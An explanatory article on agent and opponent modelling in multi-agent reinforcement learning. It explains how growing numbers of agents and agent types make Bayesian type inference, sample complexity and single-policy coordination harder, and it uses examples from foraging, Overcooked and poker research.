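# Agent and opponent modelling in multi-agent reinforcement learning: why it gets harder with many different agents

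## Agent models, types of agent and the ways a population grows

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Agent modelling means using other agents' past behaviour to predict what they will do, then using the prediction to act better. The older name is opponent modelling, because much of the early work dealt with games such as chess, and many researchers still use it even when the other agent is a teammate.

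Agent modelling predates reinforcement learning. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) traces it to fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player predicts the other's next move from the frequencies of its past moves. In 1967 the game theorist John Harsanyi analysed games whose players hold beliefs about one another's hidden "types", and later work on dialogue systems, poker and robot soccer added further methods. The survey also gives a fair picture of what the field took for granted. One table covers 29 entries, each a paper or a small group of papers, on reconstructing an agent's behaviour from its observed actions. All 29 assume that the other agents choose their actions independently of one another, and only three allow the modelled agent to change its behaviour. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues,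 2017) focuses on changes in other agents' behaviour and classifies algorithms by how they cope with them.

### Foraging with unfamiliar partners

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a toy task called level-based foraging as a running example. Robots move about a grid and collect items. Each robot and item has a level, and robots can collect an item only if they stand next to it and their levels add up to at least the item's level. At each time step a robot moves up, down, left or right, tries to collect, or does nothing, so three robots have 6³ = 216 joint actions. In the cooperative version, every robot receives a reward of 1 whenever any of them collects an item. An episode is one complete run, which ends when the items or the time run out.

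In ad hoc teamwork, a designer controls only one agent, the ego agent, which joins a team of unfamiliar agents with no prior agreement. Each teammate has a type, a distinct way of behaving that the ego agent cannot observe directly. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) lists ten types for a grid with three items. One teammate always heads for the item nearest itself, another for the item nearest the ego agent, and another for the item nearest the midpoint between them. Six more collect the items in a fixed order, one teammate for each possible order, and the last starts with the farthest item. Types can also be learned. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) mixed hand-written rules like these with teammates that had learned to forage by reinforcement learning.

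The ego agent's best move depends on its partner's habit. For example, if two robots have level 1 and every item on the grid has level 2, neither robot can collect anything alone. If the partner goes to the item nearest itself, the ego agent should go there too. If the partner goes to the item nearest the ego agent, the ego agent can pick an item and wait there for the partner. If the ego agent mistakes the first kind of partner for the second, the two may stand beside different items and earn nothing.

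### Games, policies and best responses

The usual formal description of such a task is the partially observable stochastic game. Albrecht and colleagues define it by the following parts.

| Part of the game | In the foraging grid |
|---|---|
| A set of N agents | The robots, ego agent included |
| States, with probabilities for the starting state | Positions of robots and items, and which items remain |
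| A set of actions for each agent | The six actions above |
| Transition probabilities from one state to the next, given the joint action | Robots move; a collected item disappears |
| A reward function for each agent | 1 when anyone collects an item |
| Observations for each agent, and their probabilities | What lies within the robot's field of view |

If every agent sees the whole state and everyone's past actions, the model reduces to a stochastic game, also called a Markov game.

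A policy assigns a probability to each action, given everything the agent has observed so far. It uses the whole history because the latest observation may leave out something important, such as an item the robot passed three steps ago and can no longer see. The return is the sum of an agent's rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1.

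Write U(π, σ) for the return the ego agent can expect when it follows policy π and the other agents together follow σ. A best response to σ is a policy that maximises this quantity while σ stays fixed:

BR(σ) = argmax over π of U(π, σ)

The learner's target is fixed when there is only one agent, but with several agents it depends on σ, which the ego agent does not know.

### Observe, infer, respond

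Methods for dealing with this vary, but in all of them the ego agent observes the others, infers something about them, and responds. Albrecht and Stone describe the inference step as a function that takes in part of the interaction history and returns a prediction, such as the other agent's next action, its goal, or a label like "aggressive". Hernandez-Leal and colleagues divide this step in two. The agent first forms a belief, which is a probability distribution over the ways each other agent may be arriving at its policy, and then merges beliefs that call for the same best response. It responds to the beliefs that remain.

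An explicit model produces its prediction as a separate output. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, built one for a competitive foraging game in which two agents race for food on an 11×11 grid and see only the cells near them. A transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, takes in up to fifty past observations and assigns every cell a probability of being the opponent's destination. To create its training labels, the program waits until an episode ends, then labels each step with the food the opponent went on to reach. The predicted probabilities form a heatmap, which is an extra input to the network that estimates the value of each action.

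On a map with scattered food and a short field of view, the heatmap added 0.64 items per episode against the opponent used in training, where an even split would give each side 3.5. When the experimenters blanked out the heatmap at test time, the agent collected 0.47 fewer items than a plain learner trained without one. Both figures come from a setting where the plain learner trained reliably. In a harder setting, the plain learner was often unstable and the learner with the heatmap was not. There, the heatmap learner kept an advantage even with the heatmap blanked out, so the benefit cannot have come only from prediction during play. Each figure comes from at most three training runs. The heatmap also condenses a history of observations that the plain learner never receives, a confound acknowledged in the paper, so some of the gain may come from memory and have little to do with goals.

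An implicit model has no such output. The usual example is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next and can adapt to a partner without outputting a description of it. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained one in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. The partners differed in how fast they worked at each of two subtasks, and the ego agent could decide which subtask the partner worked on. Its only training signal was the number of soups. The researchers then fitted simple linear classifiers to the network's internal state to predict the partner's speeds. At the start of an episode the classifiers did no better than ones fitted to random data, but they improved as the episode went on. They did markedly worse on an otherwise similar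 agent that could not choose the partner's subtask and so had less use for information about its speeds.

Albrecht and Stone point out that an explicit model is easier to inspect and can serve several different planning methods, while an implicit one may gain from merging prediction and planning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) criticises both. It argues that implicitly trained agents have no explicit mechanism for adapting to an opponent they did not meet in training, and that explicit models must learn a mapping from histories to whole policies, which are very large objects. The objection to implicit models seems too strong for recurrent policies. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a recurrent agent with varied partners, and it did better with new partners than either a network without memory or a recurrent network trained with a single partner. However,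 the new partners differed from the old ones only in speed, and the training and test sets shared two speed settings.

### Why a changing partner looks like a changing world

Most single-agent methods assume a stationary environment, one in which the same action in the same state always has the same probabilities of leading to each outcome. Other agents can break this assumption without any change in the rules of the game. Suppose for simplicity that everyone sees the full state s. The ego agent takes action a, the others take joint action b with probability σ(b | s), and the game moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). From the ego agent's side, the chance of reaching s′ is

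P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

If σ stays fixed, so does P, and ordinary single-agent learning is then enough, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note. If σ changes, P changes too, even though T does not. On the foraging grid, waiting beside an item used to earn a reward because the partner came over. Once the partner changes its habit, waiting earns nothing. When both sides learn, these changes can continue indefinitely. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first shifts in reply, and neither has a reason to stop adapting.

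A partner of unknown type is a different problem from a partner that changes. If each episode's partner comes from the same pool and keeps its type throughout, the ego agent doesn't know the type, but the process that generates its experience is stable. It can in principle learn one policy that gathers clues about the type early and acts on them later. The process is stable even if the partner switches between known types, as long as the odds of a switch are constant. It usually isn't stable if the partner is itself learning, because the partner may develop behaviour that was never in the pool.

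Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify other agents as not adapting, adapting slowly (with a bound on how far the policy moves between rounds) or changing abruptly. They sort algorithms into five groups by how they deal with these changes. Algorithms may ignore the changes, discard old experience in favour of new, prepare in advance for particular opponents, or learn a model of the opponent and revise it when the opponent changes. The most elaborate algorithms use theory of mind, which means they assume that the opponent is also modelling them.

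### More agents, more types, more change

"More complex populations" can therefore mean three things, and an experiment may vary one while holding the others still.

The number of agents in an episode, N, sets how many others the ego agent must model at once. With six actions each, four other robots have 1,296 joint actions and nine have about ten million. Albrecht and Stone note that treating all the others as a single combined agent captures any coordination among them, but that this agent's action space grows exponentially. Modelling each agent separately avoids this growth but assumes that the others act independently. N can also vary within an episode, as agents enter or leave, though nearly all the work in their survey kept it constant. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) lets teammates enter and leave. Each teammate acts according to a hidden type from a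 finite set, and the learner has to infer the types from behaviour.

The number of types in the population, K, sets how many kinds of behaviour the ego agent must tell apart and respond to. It is independent of N. A warehouse with a hundred robots running copies of one policy has N = 100 and K = 1, so it is not heterogeneous despite its size. In the Overcooked experiment, by contrast, the ego agent met only one partner at a time, but its training partners had six possible speed settings for each of two subtasks, which makes 36 combinations. Papoudakis and colleagues use "heterogeneity" more broadly, for differences in what agents can sense and do and in how they learn, and list it as a problem separate from non-stationarity.

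When a partner changes while the ego agent is modelling it, old evidence becomes misleading. This can happen even with only one partner at a time. Mon-Williams and colleagues included a simple form of this change in one experiment. In half of the training episodes, a new partner replaced the old one at a random point, and in the tests the replacement always had the opposite strengths.

### Counting the line-ups

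Increasing N and K together makes modelling harder than increasing either alone. A line-up is an assignment of types to the N−1 other agents. If it matters which agent has which type, each agent can independently be any of K types, so there are K^(N−1) line-ups. If only the number of agents of each type matters, there are C(K+N−2, N−1) line-ups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

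| Types (K) | Other agents (N−1) | Line-ups if it matters who is which type | Line-ups if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 625 | 70 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000,000,000 | 48,620 |

Doubling the types and roughly doubling the agents multiplies the larger count by more than a million and the smaller one by about 700. Petran and Edelkamp trained each of their agents for 30,000 episodes. Spread evenly, that would cover each of 70 line-ups more than 400 times, but it would not cover all 48,620 even once. With a single partner, both formulas give K, so the number of line-ups in a two-agent experiment is only the number of types. The 36 kinds of cook make 36 line-ups in a kitchen for two. In a kitchen for five they would make 1,679,616, or 82,251 if it does not matter which partner has which type. The total also grows if partners can change type. If each of four partners may switch once, at a known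 moment, among five types, the 625 line-ups become 25⁴ = 390,625 possible sequences.

Which count applies depends on the task. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues observe that in symmetric games a player's payoff depends on which strategies are in play, not who plays them, so it is enough to count how many agents use each strategy. Foraging robots with equal levels and random starting squares nearly meet this condition before an episode begins. Once they are on the grid, it matters whether the helpful robot is nearby or in the far corner.

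These numbers are a reason to expect difficulty but do not prove it. A line-up adds difficulty only if it requires a response that the ego agent would not have learned from other line-ups, and many do not. Some definitions of type account for this. In *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023), all teammates of one type share the same best response, so two habits with the same best response need not count twice. The ten foraging habits also become less distinct as an episode goes on, because when one item is left, all ten partners head for it. The 36 cooks differ only in two speeds, so a network can track those speeds without a separate entry for each cook. Even a correct prediction sometimes helps little. On Petran and Edelkamp's map with closely packed food, the heatmap added at most 0.23 items wherever the plain learner trained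 successfully, since an agent that loses one item finds another close by.

An agent's behaviour can also depend on which other agents are present. One of the hand-written foragers in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* follows the farthest agent it can see. With one companion, it simply follows that companion, but with four, its path depends on where the others are and on the type of agent it is currently following. An ego agent that has met each type only on its own has never seen the forager choose between companions.

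## Working out what type each agent is

An ego agent that has a list of possible types can use Bayes' rule to work out which one a companion has. It begins with a prior, which gives each type a probability before the companion has done anything. After each of the companion's actions, it multiplies every type's probability by the chance that this type would have acted that way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After actions a₁, …, a_t, the probability of type θ is

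Pr(θ | a₁, …, a_t) ∝ P(θ) · π(a₁ | h₁, θ) · … · π(a_t | h_t, θ)

where P(θ) is the prior and π(a | h, θ) is the probability that type θ takes action a after history h.

Suppose a foraging robot's type determines whether it heads for the item nearest itself, the item nearest the ego agent, or the farthest item. It takes the step its type prescribes with probability 0.8 and each of the other five actions with probability 0.04. The robot steps left, which the first two types prescribe, and then up, which only the first prescribes.

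| | Nearest itself | Nearest the ego agent | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any action | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After the step left | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
| After the step up | 0.950 | 0.048 | 0.002 |

The step left nearly eliminates the third type but does nothing to separate the other two, because both would have made it.

With several companions, the ego agent can keep a separate belief about each if their types are independent and it can see what everyone does. For K types and N−1 companions, this takes (N−1)K numbers. Ten types and nine companions need only 90 numbers, although there are a billion possible combinations of types. So inference need not grow exponentially with the population. Choosing a response takes more computation. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) combines these beliefs with an exact planning procedure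 whose running time grows exponentially with the number of players.

They also prove that the beliefs lead to accurate predictions in the long run if companions keep their types, the true types are on the list, and each true type has a nonzero prior probability. In their experiments with 78 two-player games, the ego agent had a list of ten types that included the true one. It often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty.

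An agent can sometimes predict another agent accurately without identifying its type. In one of their examples, a companion cooperates as long as the ego agent does. If the ego agent defects, the companion turns permanently hostile with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. An ego agent that never defects predicts this companion perfectly but never learns its type. To learn more, it would have to defect and risk permanent hostility, and a single hostile reaction still wouldn't identify the type, since either type could have produced it.

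### Correlated types and hidden actions

Separate beliefs about each companion can miss a pattern that involves two of them. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which one companion plays A and the other plays B, with the roles redrawn at random at every step. Each plays A half the time, so separate beliefs settle on a probability of 1/4 for each of the four combinations, including the two that never occur (both playing A and both playing B).

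That calculation adds up the evidence from each step, because multiplying it fails when types change. If the only candidate types are "always A" and "always B", a companion that plays A once and B once rules out both, and the formula divides zero by zero. However, adding can leave the agent uncertain of the right type, however much evidence it sees. If the candidates are a companion that always plays A and one that tosses a coin, and the true type is "always A", the probability assigned to that type converges to only 2/3.

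The ego agent needs a belief over whole line-ups to capture correlations between companions' types in general, and that belief has the K^(N−1) entries that separate beliefs avoid. Ignoring these correlations does less harm if companions keep their types throughout an episode, because each companion's own actions still reveal its type eventually. The ego agent loses only the information that one companion's behaviour gives about another's type.

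When actions are hidden, the ego agent's beliefs about different agents' types can become dependent even if the types themselves are independent. For example, two robots might be out of sight, each equally likely to be a collector, which always collects, or an idler, which never does. The ego agent learns only that at least one of them has collected something. This rules out two idlers and leaves the other three combinations with a probability of 1/3 each. Each robot is then a collector with probability 2/3, but multiplying the separate beliefs would give the impossible pair of idlers a probability of 1/9. With more robots out of sight, the ego agent has to track more combinations jointly. Albrecht and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone sees all states and actions, and note that models without this assumption require considerably more computation.

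### When the true type is not on the list

Bayes' rule compares the types on the list only with one another, so the ego agent can become almost certain of one even if all of them are wrong. How much this matters depends on the task. Albrecht and colleagues consider a companion that alternates left, right, left, right, and an ego agent that must match its action once. If the list contains "always right" and "left, right, right", both wrong, the ego agent succeeds on the second move, when both types and the real companion go right. If the list contains only "right, left, right, left", the ego agent picks the opposite of the companion's action every time and never finishes.

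There are two suggested safeguards in case none of the listed types fits the companion. The list can include a model that learns from the companion's behaviour, which the ego agent will eventually favour if none of the fixed types fits. The ego agent can also test a type without comparing it to the others. It generates actions that the type would probably have taken, scores both these and the companion's real actions, and rejects the type if the score for the real actions is too unusual.

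If its list of types is wrong, an agent can misjudge even a single opponent whose strategy never changes. In games such as poker, where players hold private cards, a widely used method draws a handful of strategies at random before play and treats them as the list of types. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) proves that the resulting model may never approach the opponent's true strategy, however long the game lasts.

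The proof uses rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the list contains three strategies, with these probabilities for rock, paper and scissors: (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). An equal mixture of the three would describe the opponent exactly. But over many rounds each strategy's weight depends on the product of its three probabilities, and these products are 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030. The first is the largest, so the ego agent eventually becomes almost certain that the opponent is using the first strategy. It then always plays scissors and expects to win 0.2 points a round, but it only breaks even on average, as any strategy does against an opponent that plays all three moves equally often.

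The error also made little difference to earnings in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single round of betting. Ganzfried drew 100 opponents at random and gave each method ten sampled strategies and 3,000 hands. The best sampling method earned 0.557 per hand by the end, about 3% less than the 0.576 of a perfect best response. The best equilibrium strategy, which does not try to exploit the opponent, earned 0.173. A new method that searches the whole space of strategies reached 0.573. This method is guaranteed to find the opponent's true strategy only if the ego agent keeps playing in ways that reveal enough about that strategy. Playing the best response to the current model may not reveal enough, partly because an opponent that folds never shows its card.

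Ten samples were nearly enough in this small game, but they would cover the possible strategies more thinly in a larger one. Ganzfried notes that the sampling method is practical only when the list is short.

### How many observations it takes

Even with a complete list, the ego agent needs time to tell types apart. Suppose one type cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%. Each cooperative action multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 9, and each refusal divides them by 9. If the companion really is of the first type, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

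0.9 · ln 9 − 0.1 · ln 9 ≈ 1.76

per observation. To get from even odds to 99 to 1, it must rise by ln 99 ≈ 4.60, which takes about three observations. If the types cooperate 55% and 45% of the time, each cooperative action multiplies the odds by only 1.22. The average gain is then 0.020, and the same confidence takes about 229 observations.

Separating two types near the middle of the range whose cooperation rates differ by d takes roughly ln 99 / (2d²) observations, so halving the difference quadruples the number needed. A larger K can therefore slow inference down by placing types closer together. Nine types spaced evenly between 10% and 90% are ten percentage points apart, and neighbours near the middle take well over 200 observations to separate. With seventeen types in the same range, the gap is five points and neighbours near the middle need about 900.

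Adding types does not necessarily make them harder to tell apart, however. The foraging habits differ in which item a robot goes for first, and a new habit can be as distinct as the old ones. In *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) analyse a learner that faces one of L hidden environments in each episode, and mention a population of possible opponents as one application. They assume that any two environments differ by at least δ in every situation. For two cooperation rates, δ would be the gap between them. To learn a nearly optimal policy from a reasonable amount of data, the learner needs episodes of at least about log(L/ε)/δ² steps, where ε is the error it can tolerate, and slightly longer episodes are sufficient. The required length grows with the inverse square of the gap, as in the cooperation example, but only logarithmically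 with the number of types. Going from ten equally distinct types to a hundred therefore lengthens the episodes needed far less than cutting the gap to a tenth.

Confusing near-identical types may lose the ego agent little reward in a single step. Albrecht and colleagues say that, in planning, very similar types lead to very similar forecasts, so keeping both on the list is redundant. Suppose waiting for the companion earns 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, while working alone earns 0.5. The ego agent should wait for a companion that cooperates 55% of the time and work alone beside one that cooperates 45% of the time. Confusing these two types loses it 0.05 a step on average, compared with 0.40 for confusing types that cooperate 90% and 10% of the time.

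The reply is weaker over a long interaction, because the mistake that loses less per step also lasts longer. An ego agent that acted on the wrong guess until it had enough evidence would lose about 11 points in the close case (229 steps at 0.05) and about 1 in the easy case (three steps at 0.40). In a 50-step episode it could lose at most 2.5 points in the close case, so the reply is stronger there. The reply also assumes that similar behaviour has similar consequences. Two teammates may carry loads equally well except that one drops its load once in a hundred trips. The first drop takes a hundred trips on average to appear, but if the load is valuable enough, the difference matters from the start.

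### Learning the types from scratch

So far the ego agent has known how each type behaves. If it must learn this too, the number of types can matter far more. Theorists study this problem using the latent Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a stochastic game with one agent. The ego agent faces one when its partner's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, and each type of partner creates a different process. In the latent version, the environment picks one of M processes at random at the start of each episode, and the learner is never told which.

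Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, proved that in the worst case, a learner needs a number of episodes at least proportional to

(SA/M)^M / ε²

to come within ε of the best achievable return, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For 100 states and six actions, and ignoring ε and constant factors, two types give 90,000 and five give about 25 billion.

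In the worst case, which resembles a combination lock, only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only under one of the types. A wrong sequence earns nothing and gives no clue to the right one, so the learner can do little except try them all. Partners in a foraging game reveal much more, because a robot's first few steps already give some evidence of where it is heading.

The lower bound grows exponentially with the number of types but not with the length of the episode. Until recently, the number of samples that general algorithms needed also grew exponentially with episode length. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm that avoids this without special assumptions about the processes. The number of samples it needs matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors, so "tractable" here means tractable for a small, fixed number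 of types.

With several partners, each line-up creates its own process, and five types among four companions make at least 70 line-ups. These line-ups all combine the same five behaviours, whereas the bound allows the processes to be unrelated, so it would be wrong to put 70 straight into the exponent. A learner that exploits the shared behaviours may need far fewer episodes than one that treats each line-up as new.

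The learner can avoid the exponential growth under several conditions. In the 2021 paper, Kwon and colleagues show that a polynomial number of episodes is enough if the learner is told the type at the end of each episode and has a good way of computing policies from what it has learned. Revealing the type is easy in simulation, because a designer who trains the ego agent with a partner pool (a chosen set of policies) knows which partner took part in each episode.

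Without such labels, the learner can still sort the episodes by type if the types differ clearly in every state and under every action, the episodes are long enough, and the learner starts with a roughly correct model of each type. In a test with seven types, 15 states and three actions, a learner that started from a good model did as well as one with labels, while one that started from random guesses settled on a poor policy. The learner can do without the starting model under further assumptions, mainly that short stretches of experience carry enough information to distinguish the types and that it has a way to reach every state.

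The requirement that types behave differently in every state is strict. Foraging robots don't meet it when only one item is left, because every type heads for that item. Chen and colleagues require only that the types' behaviour diverges over the course of an episode, whatever the learner does.

### From lists to embeddings

Most recent methods train a neural network to compress observations of an agent into an embedding, a short vector of numbers, instead of using an explicit list of types. They then use the embedding to predict the agent's behaviour. Similar agents should receive similar embeddings, and an unfamiliar agent's embedding can fall between those of familiar agents.

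*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early example, ToMnet, which has three networks. The first processes each of an agent's past episodes separately and adds up the results to form an embedding of its character. The second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The third uses both and the current state to predict the agent's next action, the objects it will consume and the places it will visit.

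The simplest test used agents that ignored their surroundings and chose moves at random from fixed probabilities. In one population nearly every agent had a single favourite move, and in another the agents chose more evenly. After training on 1,000 agents from one population, ToMnet's predictions for new agents from that population came close to those of exact Bayesian inference. The predictions were worse when the new agents came from a different population, because the network had in effect learned the wrong prior. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that training on a mixture of the two helped. The network then learned a prior that covered both kinds of agent, and it adjusted its predictions to the kind it observed.

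A harder test used agents that had learned by reinforcement learning to find objects in a maze. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. With four preferred objects and ten separately trained networks for each combination of kind and preferred object, there were 120 agents for training and another 120 for testing. ToMnet inferred each agent's kind from a few past episodes. It also separated the agents with sight but no memory into two groups the researchers had not known about, one following walls to the left and the other to the right. The researchers found it hard to see any pattern in the embeddings until they limited how much information these could hold.

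These results cover different kinds of agents but not many agents at once, because each observed agent was alone in its maze. ToMnet observed from outside with a full view. The 120 test agents were new individuals, but they came from the same three kinds and had the same four preferences as the training agents. ToMnet didn't act on its predictions, so the experiments don't show whether the predictions would help an agent earn more reward.

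Two methods from 2021, LIAM and MeLIBA, used embeddings of other agents to inform an agent's own decisions. LIAM trains a recurrent network to reconstruct the other agents' observations and actions from the ego agent's own. It needs the others' data only during training. MeLIBA keeps two embeddings for each opponent, one for its lasting character and one for its current mental state, much as ToMnet does, and trains them to predict the opponent's actions. It assumes that the ego agent can see the opponent's full behaviour both in training and during play. A 2024 method, OMG, predicts a future state of the game instead, on the grounds that predicting the next action is too short-sighted.

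### More varied opponents

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared all three with their own method, MIX, which uses four encoders instead of committing to a single target. The encoders are trained to predict the opponents' actions, the opponents' current observations, the future state, and the ego agent's own future rewards. Another network learns how much weight to give each encoder while the ego agent learns to play. The baseline was an ego agent with no opponent model and no memory.

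| Game | Opponents | What the ego agent sees | Opponent policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 33 to 50 hands per episode | 1 | Its own card and the betting; the opponent's card after each hand | Six hand-written for training, six others for testing |
| Predator-prey, with the ego agent as prey | 3 | Only what is nearby | Learned, at three levels of diversity |
| Level-based foraging | 1 | Everything | Learned, at three levels of diversity |
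| Football, running at goal with the ball | 6 | Everything | One built-in program |

To control diversity, the researchers trained the opponents one after another and rewarded each for acting differently from the average of those before it. They set this reward to zero, low or high. Higher diversity therefore means policies that are further apart, not more policies. By the reasoning about cooperation rates, such opponents should be easier to tell apart, and mistaking one for another should do more harm.

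The results fit that expectation. Against opponents seen in training, the differences between methods generally widened as the opponents became more diverse, and MIX's lead was clearest against the most diverse ones. In predator-prey, MIX was ahead throughout. In foraging, OMG matched MIX at zero and low diversity. In Kuhn poker, where a hand lasts only two or three steps, MIX and LIAM did best against both familiar and unfamiliar opponents.

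Every method did worse against unfamiliar opponents in predator-prey and foraging, including the one with no model. The methods ranked much the same, although the results were noisier and OMG was slightly ahead of MIX in foraging at zero diversity. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues report most of these comparisons as learning curves averaged over five or ten training runs, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

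In predator-prey at zero diversity, OMG did worse than the baseline with no agent model, even against opponents it had trained with. The researchers think this is because OMG tries to predict the whole future state, which is difficult when the prey can see only a small area. They also tested each of MIX's four encoders alone, and every one did poorly in at least one game. Predicting future rewards worked best in predator-prey and foraging but did poorly in Kuhn poker, where it was more useful to predict the opponent's observations, which include its hidden card. The best prediction target for an agent model therefore depends on the game as well as on the opponents.

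To test whether the embeddings identified individual opponents, the researchers trained a linear classifier to name the opponent from the embedding. In poker, predator-prey and foraging, it scored well above chance and consistently better than with embeddings from an untrained network of the same design. Memory alone seems unlikely to explain MIX's advantage. When the prey could see all the predators, a single-encoder version with memory and the same prediction targets did no better than the baseline, but the full version still outperformed it.

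Football had the most opponents, and MIX clearly outperformed the other methods there over 20 training runs. However, all six opponents ran the same program at the same difficulty, so N was 7 and K was 1. The researchers therefore left football out of the identification test. MIX's advantage must have come from something other than working out types, perhaps better forecasts of where the defenders would run. MIX also summarises all the opponents in a single embedding, which in football never had to record which opponent behaved in which way.

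## One policy that must suit many types of partner

All six football opponents were of one type. In the opposite case, the ego agent has a single partner, which may be any one of many types. With K types there are only K line-ups, but the ego agent still has to learn a suitable response to each type, and most methods train one policy to produce all of these responses.

Much of the research concerns zero-shot coordination, in which the ego agent must cooperate with an unfamiliar partner without further training. This is hard because many tasks have several good solutions that are incompatible with each other. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both step to their own left or both step to their own right, but they collide if one steps left and the other steps right. An agent trained in self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner, settles on one such convention and may never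 learn to respond to another.

### Building a partner pool

The usual recipe has two stages. The designer first builds a partner pool of policies σ₁, …, σₙ and freezes them, then trains the ego agent to maximise its average return across the pool:

π* = argmax over π of (1/n) · Σ_i U(π, σ_i)

The result is a best response to the pool as a whole. The pool's size n can be larger than K because several partners may behave similarly.

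Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, called their version Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents in self-play on Overcooked, each from a different random starting point so that they could arrive at different conventions. They saved each agent before training, halfway to its final score and at the end, which gave 96 partners of varying skill. Including the weaker partners in the pool more than doubled the number of soups the ego agent delivered when teamed with a model of a human player, from 4.7 per episode with only fully trained partners in the pool to 10.6.

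Independent training runs can still produce similar partners, so Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward the pool for variety. They average the partners' action probabilities in each state and add a bonus for the entropy of that average, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the actions. This bonus can be high even when the partners behave alike, because two partners that each choose left or right at random have the same 50/50 average as one that always goes left and one that always goes right.

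An ego agent that maximises its average return can do well by collecting points with easy partners and neglecting difficult ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also sample a partner more often the worse the ego agent does with it.

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) varied the number of types directly. A language model described different ways of playing Overcooked and then wrote a program for each. Every pool had eight places, filled with copies of one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct programs, so the amount of training stayed the same. With one or two types, every ego agent failed completely with at least one held-out partner. With three or more types, the reward with the worst partner was higher, reaching as much as 39 on average. The average reward across partners rose by 34% when a fourth type was added and then levelled off. Up to eight types, more variety helped a single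 policy, or at least did not harm it.

### How a single policy ends up playing safe

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) argues that variety among partners eventually becomes hard for one policy to use. It illustrates this with a signalling game for two agents, Alice and Bob. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, A to D. Bob sees the signal and guesses the number. A right guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Either agent can bail out for 0 points. Bob learns the true number after each round.

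Pairs that train together develop private codes. In one pair, B may mean 2 and C may mean 3, while in another pair the meanings are reversed. The ego agent plays Bob with an Alice from a different pair. If Alice always signals and each number has its own signal, the best possible scores over 16 rounds are as follows.

| Codes in the pool, equally common | Bob without memory | Bob with memory |
|---|---|---|
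| One | 16 | 16 |
| Two, which swap the meanings of B and C | 8 | About 15 |
| All 24 | 0 | About 13 |

With two codes, a Bob without memory can answer A and D correctly but gains nothing on average from B and C. With all 24 codes, each signal is equally likely to mean any of the four numbers, so a guess loses half a point on average and bailing out is best. A Bob with memory needs to see what three signals mean before it can work out the fourth. It bails out the first time each of those three appears and answers correctly in the other 13 rounds.

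A large pool therefore does an ideal learner little harm, but the ideal policy is hard to reach by trial and error. Bailing out earns 0 from the start, while a Bob that guesses before it has learned to use the revealed numbers loses points. Adapting requires memory and a separate response to each code. Ni and colleagues call the safe policy of bailing out a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it even though a very different policy would do better. With a small pool of Alices, a single Bob did about as well as their own method in their experiment, but it adapted less and fell behind as the pool grew.

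A generalist can also favour the most common type. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players may buzz in before the question ends. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. Most of the recorded human opponents buzzed between a quarter and halfway through the question. A standard learner averaged 1.67 points against them but −1.01 against opponents who waited until the last quarter, because it often buzzed too early with a wrong answer.

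The researchers' own method, DRON, did better against both groups, with 1.92 and 0.56. The version behind these figures uses a mixture of experts, a set of networks that each estimate the value of every action. Another network looks at the opponent's record and decides how much weight each expert gets:

Q(s, a) = Σ_i w_i · Q_i(s, a)

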